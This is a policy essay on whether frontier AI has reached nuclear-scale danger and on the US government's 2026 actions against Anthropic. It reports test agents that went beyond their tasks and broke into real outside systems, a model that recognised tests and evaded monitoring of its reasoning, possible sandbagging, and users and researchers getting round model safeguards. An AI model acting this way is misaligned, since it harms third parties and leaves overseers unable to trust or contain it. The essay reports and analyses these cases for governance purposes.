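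Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since the trial. A team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Three of its members have since given a more specific reason for caution in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

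The team focused on a planning decision that required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choice, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and that only 29 people ended up using a workable plan. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent.

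Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may have been more capable than the other participants, so we can't assume that the others would have done as well with a good plan. Still, a repeat of the trial with current models would quite likely find a larger effect, though nobody has published one.

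The evidence for 2026 comes mostly from the companies' own testing. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, makes the same judgement about that model "with some uncertainty".

A CB-1 finding is compatible with the trial's disappointing results, since the models are about a year newer than those in the trial and CB-1 concerns people with some technical background. The finding doesn't establish how many people could die, because the level covers both chemical and biological weapons. A CB-2 finding would be more alarming, because Anthropic reserves that level for help with new weapons of catastrophic potential.

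Anthropic's November tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time but does not yet give them good plans. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model on two research problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

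Outsiders can't easily tell how close this is to CB-2. thezvi agrees that the model falls short, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the judgement depended on tests that take a lot of human work, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. These complaints are fair, because a threshold that depends so heavily on judgement could be crossed without anyone noticing.

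An independent test of OpenAI's newest model also points to gradual change. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. SecureBio was more worried about the safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

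Some evidence points to worrying use outside tests. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Some of the users got round the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

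The same summary quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who thinks AI amplifies such users' existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. If she is right, the most immediate danger comes from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. They are far less common than angry individuals, but each is much more likely to succeed. The summary also mentions an alleged plot in India whose suspects had consulted chatbots, though it isn't clear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

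### Nuclear weapons and the limits of advice

AI advice can add much less to a nuclear weapons project than to a biological one, because advice can't supply the uranium or plutonium. A small sample of a living organism can be grown into a large stock, but a group that wants a nuclear bomb has to produce fissile material in large, specialised plants or take it from somebody who guards it.

Suppose that a group has a one in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material for a nuclear bomb and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of building one that works. Its overall chance is about one in 33,000. An AI adviser that made construction certain would raise this to one in 10,000, but no higher, because help with construction would not improve the group's chance of getting the material.

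This limit is weaker for governments. A country that already has enrichment plants might use AI to run them better or solve engineering problems faster, although it would probably also have capable physicists. An AI system might also help a group plan a theft. But a novice with a chatbot, the main worry in biology, is a much less plausible nuclear threat.

AI companies still have reason to screen questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built a classifier to do this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads. A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does. NNSA staff first spent a year probing Anthropic's models for dangerous answers, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. To protect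 the agency's secrets and the data of Anthropic's users, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent correctly overall, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. Concerning prompts are much rarer among real users. If one nuclear conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught. A test of a few hundred prompts could easily miss an error rate that low.

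When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

This is a useful model safeguard, but it can't screen conversations with a model that someone runs on their own machine. Building it also doesn't show that Claude could help anyone make a bomb, since a company might sensibly want to monitor for attempts anyway.

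### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence of dangerous ability is much stronger for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models try to break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI later reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

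By the end of the year, AISI's hardest cyber range was too easy to test the limits of two OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes tests on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a success rate below about 78 per cent would be unlikely to succeed in all of them.

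The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI's task was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection. The network had automated defences but no people watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into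 any well-defended organisation.

AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It was describing what the models could do, and better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner might well improve their performance. This is consistent with Haigh's warning, which was about what would happen to a real organisation, whose security staff might notice the attack and stop it. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so organisations without such staff have little reason to be reassured by the caveats.

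OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model three months earlier. In *Path to Astra*, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Some of the outside evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security firm Irregular, though Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

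GPT-6.2 Astra went further in November, when it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These results are hard to reconcile with the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about well-defended systems, though a model can also qualify by carrying out new kinds of attack, and OpenAI applies its labels when it can't rule an ability out. The Critical label is strong evidence that the company is worried, but weaker evidence that the model can do everything in the definition.

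### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Criminals and spies were also using AI against real targets by then. On 30 November the Canadian government disclosed that intruders apparently using AI tools had been active in its networks over several weeks and had breached a system for issuing export permits. The foreign ministry took the system offline and restored it by 28 November. Canada did not say who was responsible or whether the intruders had taken any information. Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an AI-enabled attack had forced the welfare and pensions department to take some services offline. The European Commission had shut down several applications after an AI-assisted attack that it first detected on 22 October. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) describes all three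 attacks.

In these cases, AI seems to have sped up familiar attacks more than it enabled new ones. Canadian officials said many of the techniques were well known, but AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses more quickly (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). That speed still matters a great deal when a defender needs a week to install a repair.

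The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) lists a much larger loss, the theft of US$6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, among recent AI-related incidents. It does not explain what AI contributed, so this is not a claim to rely on.

None of the three governments reported deaths. Stolen records and closed websites are serious harms, but they are different in kind from the destruction of a city. In Zero Energy, the models' task was to gain administrative control of a research company's computers. To kill people on a large scale, an attacker would also have to use control of computers to cause physical damage in many places at once, and no public test has shown a model doing that.

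### Test agents that reached real systems

AI agents also attacked real systems in 2026 without any malicious user. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and that code from one of them had run on 15 systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI's own agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October.

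The damage from these incidents was small. The agents gained unauthorized access, and the victims had to investigate and clean up, but nobody is publicly known to have died or been injured. A person could go to prison for doing the same, but the harm was far less than a nuclear weapon would cause.

The incidents are more worrying as evidence about control. The organisations involved employ some of the world's leading AI safety specialists, yet all three failed to contain agents in tests they had designed. Anthropic responded by raising its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". The change is modest, but the company had commercial reasons to prefer the lower rating.

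Behavioural tests of models may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading checks on its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries that such a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous biology. There is no public evidence that it did, but a low score is less reassuring when the model knows it is being tested.

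### Ability, harm and what could still happen

The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against nuclear-scale danger, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose models with current abilities have been in use for a year and nobody has used one to kill a large number of people. If such attacks happened at random, three times a year on average, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of a year without one, so a quiet year is good evidence against a rate that high. But if they happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of a quiet year. One quiet year therefore does almost nothing to rule out the lower rate, which would still be disastrous if each attack killed a million people.

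Demonstrated ability has the opposite weakness, because it can make harm seem closer than it is. AISI tested models without safeguards, but the Anthropic model available to most people has strong ones. An attacker seeking the full ability has to bypass the safeguards, pass the vetting for a less restricted version, steal the weights, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. That wait may be short, since AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed. However, it cautioned that they might not match the more recent jumps as quickly.

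The argument that current systems have already reached nuclear-scale danger would probably rest on biology. Anthropic admits it is uncertain about CB-2, its models already save experts weeks of work, and a single successful biological attack could kill more people than a hydrogen bomb. On this view, a company that can't confidently rule out such an ability should act as though it exists. This is a reasonable argument for strong safeguards, but it doesn't establish that the ability exists, and the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's exercise are evidence that it did not in November.

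Every major finding of dangerous ability in biology comes from a benchmark, a panel of graders or a company's judgement, and the one large trial in a real laboratory found no significant effect on its main measure. This gives sceptics a reasonable argument, though it has weakened since Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the trial's result to errors that newer models don't make. It would be useful to repeat the trial with the models of late 2026 and participants who have some technical training, in large enough numbers to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Anthropic's CB-1 findings would look too cautious if participants did no better with AI than without it, while the danger would be much harder to dismiss as speculation if they did several times better.

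## Does it matter which laboratory built the model?

The American government took two steps against Anthropic in 2026, and neither named any other AI developer. In February and March it shut the company out of military work as a "supply chain risk", and in June it put export controls on the company's two newest models. Some people defended the first step by arguing that no state can let a private company set the terms for a technology as powerful as a nuclear weapon. It isn't obvious why that argument should apply to Anthropic and not to its competitors.

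### Two clauses in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the original contract for classified work ruled out mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that find, track and kill people without human intervention. The Trump administration renewed the contract in the summer of 2025 with much the same limits and raised its value to as much as $200 million.

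That autumn the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. Ball illustrated the second problem with location data from phone apps, which the government can already buy legally. Most people are protected mainly because no agency has enough analysts to study them all, and AI could remove that protection without any change in the law.

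The department denied wanting to do either. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

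Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The narrower formal designation on 3 March kept Anthropic's products out of the department's systems and contracts but left contractors free to use Claude for other work.

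Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that it had demanded an approval role in operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This is the department's best point, because no commander wants to call a supplier during a battle. The argument about a remote shutdown is much weaker, because Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the department is running it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

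### Two courts and two statutes

The department had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results, mainly because Congress had worded the laws differently.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
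| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

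In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings users cannot inspect. Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic stood out only because officials said they could not trust it, and that their distrust came from its criticism of them. She found that the government had violated the statute and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

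The appeals judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but the majority held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms.

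The California record makes both incidents look less serious. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. The appeals court could still rule as it did because it asked only whether the Secretary's fear was reasonable. That standard is easy to meet in a decision about which supplier to use, and it is a poor guide to whether one company's models are more dangerous than another's.

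The ruling is also too broad. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might now count as a supply chain risk. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that officials could use the label against any contractor that enforces terms they dislike.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit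 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Only one of the two rulings found the Pentagon's action unlawful, so Rebecca Gibbons's remark that the courts found it unlawful is only partly correct.

The talks had not settled the matter either. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a wider disagreement than the one in the California record, which was over two uses. Other parts of the government had been working with the company on Mythos.

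### Thompson and Smith on private power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published the best-known defence of the government's position within days of the ban. He asked what would follow if Amodei's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons were literally true. Thompson argues that international law ultimately depends on power, and that a few capabilities are strong enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea (quoted in Gruber, 2026). If AI is one of those capabilities, he reasons, then Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no government would tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

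Thompson also makes a democratic argument, which is that voters elected the president and not Amodei. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called the essay a "full-throated case for fascism", whereas Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Gruber added that Congress had been absent from the affair. His point somewhat weakens Thompson's argument, because Congress had passed no law specifying which military uses AI companies must permit, and the department was trying to settle the question by contract.

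In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith bases the argument on the state's monopoly of force. A government that a private army can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. One bomb would not defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy any city, and the military could not stop him. Smith reasons that if frontier AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear bomb, a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking to own one. He dislikes how the administration behaved and considers Amodei a friend, but still thinks Anthropic must submit.

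Both arguments apply much more strongly to what a company can do with its model than to what it refuses to sell. If Anthropic had signed the contract Hegseth wanted, it would still have held the weights of its most capable models on its own servers, with every ability that worries Thompson and Smith. The "all lawful uses" clause would have given the department a more useful product without reducing Anthropic's power. To reduce that power, the government would need something like inspection, licensing or public ownership, none of which was in dispute in February.

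Some of Anthropic's opponents have also used its warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the threats from frontier models when it urged the appeals court not to rehear the case. It is fair to hold a company to what it says, but if warning about a danger makes a developer more likely to face penalties than a competitor with equally capable models, developers will learn not to give warnings.

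### The consistency argument

Thompson's critics can accept his premise and ask why he stops at Anthropic. Their reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state cannot let a private company control power comparable to nuclear weapons on the company's own terms.
2. A company has that power because of what its models can do, not because of who runs it.
3. Several companies have models of similar ability, or soon will.
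4. So if the state must bring one of these companies under control, it must apply the same test to all of them.

The first premise is persuasive if "control" means being able to use the power oneself, but less so if it means declining to supply that power for a particular purpose, because the government can usually buy from someone else. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. But the department depended on Anthropic more than this suggests, since Ball says that Claude was then the only large language model available on classified systems. For a few months, a refusal from Anthropic could limit what the military did, which was a good reason to find a second supplier quickly.

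Defenders of the ban would probably dispute the second premise. Thompson objected to a company that was openly seeking independence from American control, so perhaps power is intolerable only when its owner is also defiant. Thayer (2026) makes a good practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. A supplier may criticise the government or turn down its business, but the military faces uncertainty if the maker of a system it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

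Defiance matters to a customer, but it is a less useful guide to who holds dangerous power, because a company that cooperates with one president may refuse the next. OpenAI, which the department turned to after breaking with Anthropic, also sets limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In March, Ball described OpenAI's approach as relying on technical safeguards, with a model that could recognise and refuse forbidden requests. The appeals court treated training a model to refuse tasks as what made Anthropic a risk, so on its reading OpenAI could qualify too. The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement and rejected Anthropic's, which is an important difference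 between the two negotiations but not evidence of how much power either company has.

The third premise is partly a prediction. Thompson wrote in March that current models were "obviously not yet so powerful" that they rivalled the American military, and by December nobody had publicly demonstrated nuclear-scale danger. But Anthropic was not the only leading developer. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks. If either company was nearing the power that Thompson describes, there was at least as much reason to think it was OpenAI, which the department had chosen to replace Anthropic after banning it.

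The conclusion follows from the premises, but Thompson could accept it without giving up his position. Smith more or less accepts it already, since his imagined rulers of the future include Sam Altman and Elon Musk as well as Amodei. The argument works only against using the nuclear comparison to justify penalizing Anthropic alone. A government that is content to leave OpenAI and Google in private hands evidently does not believe that their models are already like nuclear weapons. It must have another reason for treating Anthropic differently, and the one it gave in court was a contract dispute.

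A defender could answer that governments have to start somewhere, and that police do not stop every speeding driver. This would be more convincing if the administration had then acted against the other companies. Instead, it made a voluntary accord with six companies, including Anthropic. The White House announced the same deadlines for all six at a meeting on 3 December, including an end-of-year deadline for hiring an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By then the administration was treating Anthropic like its competitors on safety while still banning it as a military supplier.

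### Ball's objection from property and law

Dean Ball concedes more to the government than most of Anthropic's defenders do. In an essay quoted by Noahpinion, he agrees that private companies probably should not set policy limits on the military, and that the military probably should not accept them. But two administrations had accepted such limits, and the contract was legal. He argues that the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. By threatening the company's other business, the department was telling every American firm to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Ball thinks this abolishes private property in principle, because people don't really own something if they must sell it on whatever terms the government chooses.

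On EconTalk, Ball added the commercial argument that punishing a company for its contract terms erodes American companies' reputation for independence. Foreign customers hesitate to rely on Chinese technology companies because they assume the Chinese military can direct those companies. American companies have benefited from being seen as independent, and Ball used to tell foreign officials that they would be doing business with Microsoft, not with the US government.

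The designation didn't destroy Anthropic, which floated on the stock market on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. That is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because the government never fully enforced Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, and the San Francisco court later ruled the ban unlawful. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

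Ball and Thompson disagree less than they seem to, because Thompson is predicting what a state will do when it faces a rival power, while Ball is describing how a state with laws ought to do it. If AI did become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the state would have to limit property rights to some extent, as it already does for uranium. Ball's objection would still rule out ad hoc punishment by social media post, but it would be much weaker against a statute that Congress passed in advance, that applied to every developer above the same threshold, and that companies could challenge in court.

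### The June export controls

The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a better test of equal treatment, because the government acted over a dangerous ability, not a contract. Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

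Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of why the government issued the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government issued the order after learning of their report. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

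If those results are right, the order treated models with similar abilities differently. It named two models from one company, although a competitor's model on open sale could do everything described in the report. The mismatch is clearest with Kimi K2.7, which was built in China, so an American export control can't stop foreigners from using it.

The government still had a reasonable case on 12 June. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind safeguards, and somebody had got past part of those safeguards three days after release. Officials could not yet know whether the technique exposed only routine skills or the full strength of Mythos. GPT-5.5 might give the same answer to one question and still have much weaker abilities behind its safeguards. A temporary restriction while experts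 checked was therefore defensible and consistent with a rule based on capability. By 30 June, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, government testers had examined the safeguards, and the controls had been lifted.

OpenAI received gentler treatment that month, with a vetting agreement for GPT-5.6 instead of a ban. The difference may have reflected the models' abilities or the order of events. Outsiders can't tell which, because there was no published threshold for what combination of ability and weakness in the safeguards would lead to a ban. Anthropic is right that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers, though it has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Without a common rule, neither the government nor its critics can show whether two cases were alike.

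### When the developer does change the risk

A model's origin still matters. Two models with the same test scores can pose very different dangers, and the most important difference may be how well the laboratories guard them. Suppose two laboratories have identical models, and spies have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from one and a 30 per cent chance of stealing them from the other. Over three years, the chance of a theft is about 6 per cent at the first and 66 per cent at the second. A government worried about who might get hold of the model would have good reason to treat the two laboratories differently.

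A model's safeguards can matter as much as which laboratory built it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training run at the same laboratory, yet Anthropic thought only one was safe enough for the public. Judging their risk therefore requires looking at the safeguards and the list of users rather than the laboratory's name. Open-weight release is the extreme case, because the developer then controls neither the safeguards nor who uses the model.

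A developer's record is also useful evidence, but the incidents of 2026 do not sort developers neatly into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations. How each company responded may be more informative than the incident itself, particularly whether it reported the incident promptly and let outsiders investigate. A developer should be judged on this kind of conduct, and not on a history of criticising the government, which is no evidence that it will lose control of its models.

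Nationality matters mainly because it affects what a government can check and enforce. American officials can inspect an American laboratory, subpoena its staff and take it to court, but they can do little of this to a laboratory in Beijing. A hostile government might also order its companies to hide a weakness in a model they sell abroad. Congress wrote section 3252 with such sabotage in mind, which is why the word "adversary" mattered so much in San Francisco. Nationality is still only a rough guide, since a laboratory in an allied country can have far better security than a careless domestic one.

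In each of these cases, the relevant fact could be true of any developer. A company could also improve its poor security, or become careless after a change of management. This is a good reason to regulate developers according to their security, safeguards and conduct rather than by a list of trusted and distrusted names.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball has himself argued for rules based on the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that duties should begin when a company has certain features, such as very high spending on AI research and development, instead of when one model passes a compute threshold. Much of the danger comes from what a laboratory does as a whole, which a rule triggered by a single model can miss. The laboratory may use a powerful model internally for months before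 releasing it, and its security, training methods and management affect every model it makes.

This proposal is consistent with Ball's objection to the Pentagon's ban. A spending threshold takes account of who the developer is, but it applies to every company above the threshold, and companies know the rule in advance. It would have covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. As with compute thresholds, a small company with a dangerous model could stay below it, so regulators would also need a capability threshold.

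The rules on nuclear weapons contain a much blunter distinction. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. India first tested a device in 1974, so it cannot qualify under this definition, however large its arsenal becomes or responsibly it behaves.

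Someone who thinks that identity should count could cite this treaty as a precedent. They could argue that the most successful treaty on dangerous weapons treated states with similar capabilities differently, and that recognising only five nuclear powers made the world safer than recognising every state able to build a bomb would have. The argument has some merit, because the negotiators could not make the existing powers disarm, and a fixed date stopped the privileged group from growing.

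The date has serious drawbacks as a model for AI companies, though. It rewarded the states that had moved first, whether or not they were the safest, and India cited this discrimination when it refused to join. A similar cut-off for AI would give today's leading laboratories permanent privileges and shut out a newcomer with better security. It also would not justify the penalty Anthropic received, since Anthropic was one of the leaders.

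The rest of the treaty treats its members more equally. Every member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, even if nobody suspects it of wanting a bomb. The agency can then adjust its work to what it finds, carrying out fewer routine inspections where it has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Sweden and Iran thus took on the same basic obligation, but the agency has had far more work to do in Iran.

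### One threshold with duties that vary

AI law could copy that arrangement. For example, a legislature could set the threshold at the ability to give a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon, and an independent body could test models for it. Any developer whose model met the threshold would have to report it, protect the weights to a minimum standard and disclose serious incidents. Further duties would depend on what inspectors found. The table shows how this might work.

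| Finding | Further duty | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could steal the weights in a test | Keep the model off any system connected to the internet | Passing a new security test |
| Users can get round the safeguards and reach the dangerous ability | Restrict access to vetted users | A repair that independent testers confirm |
| The developer concealed an incident | Resident inspectors | Two years of accurate reporting |
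| The developer plans to publish the weights | A test with all safeguards removed, before release | A result below the threshold |
| A hostile government can direct the developer | No use in sensitive public systems | A change of ownership or control |

Two companies with equally capable models could face very different burdens under this scheme, and both would know why. Inspectors would still have to use judgement, and a hostile official could interpret a finding unfairly, so companies would need a right of appeal. The safeguards row would be the hardest to apply because people find minor ways round almost every model's safeguards. Anthropic and several other companies have proposed scoring each bypass technique on four measures that don't depend on who built the model: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker could use it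 and how easily someone could find it.

If such a scheme had existed in June, officials who received the Amazon report could have run the same test on GPT-5.5 and the other models Anthropic later tried. They might have restricted Fable 5 for a few days while they did so, because the model behind its safeguards was more capable. If the bypass gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere, the officials would have had to lift the restriction or extend it to every model that could do the same.

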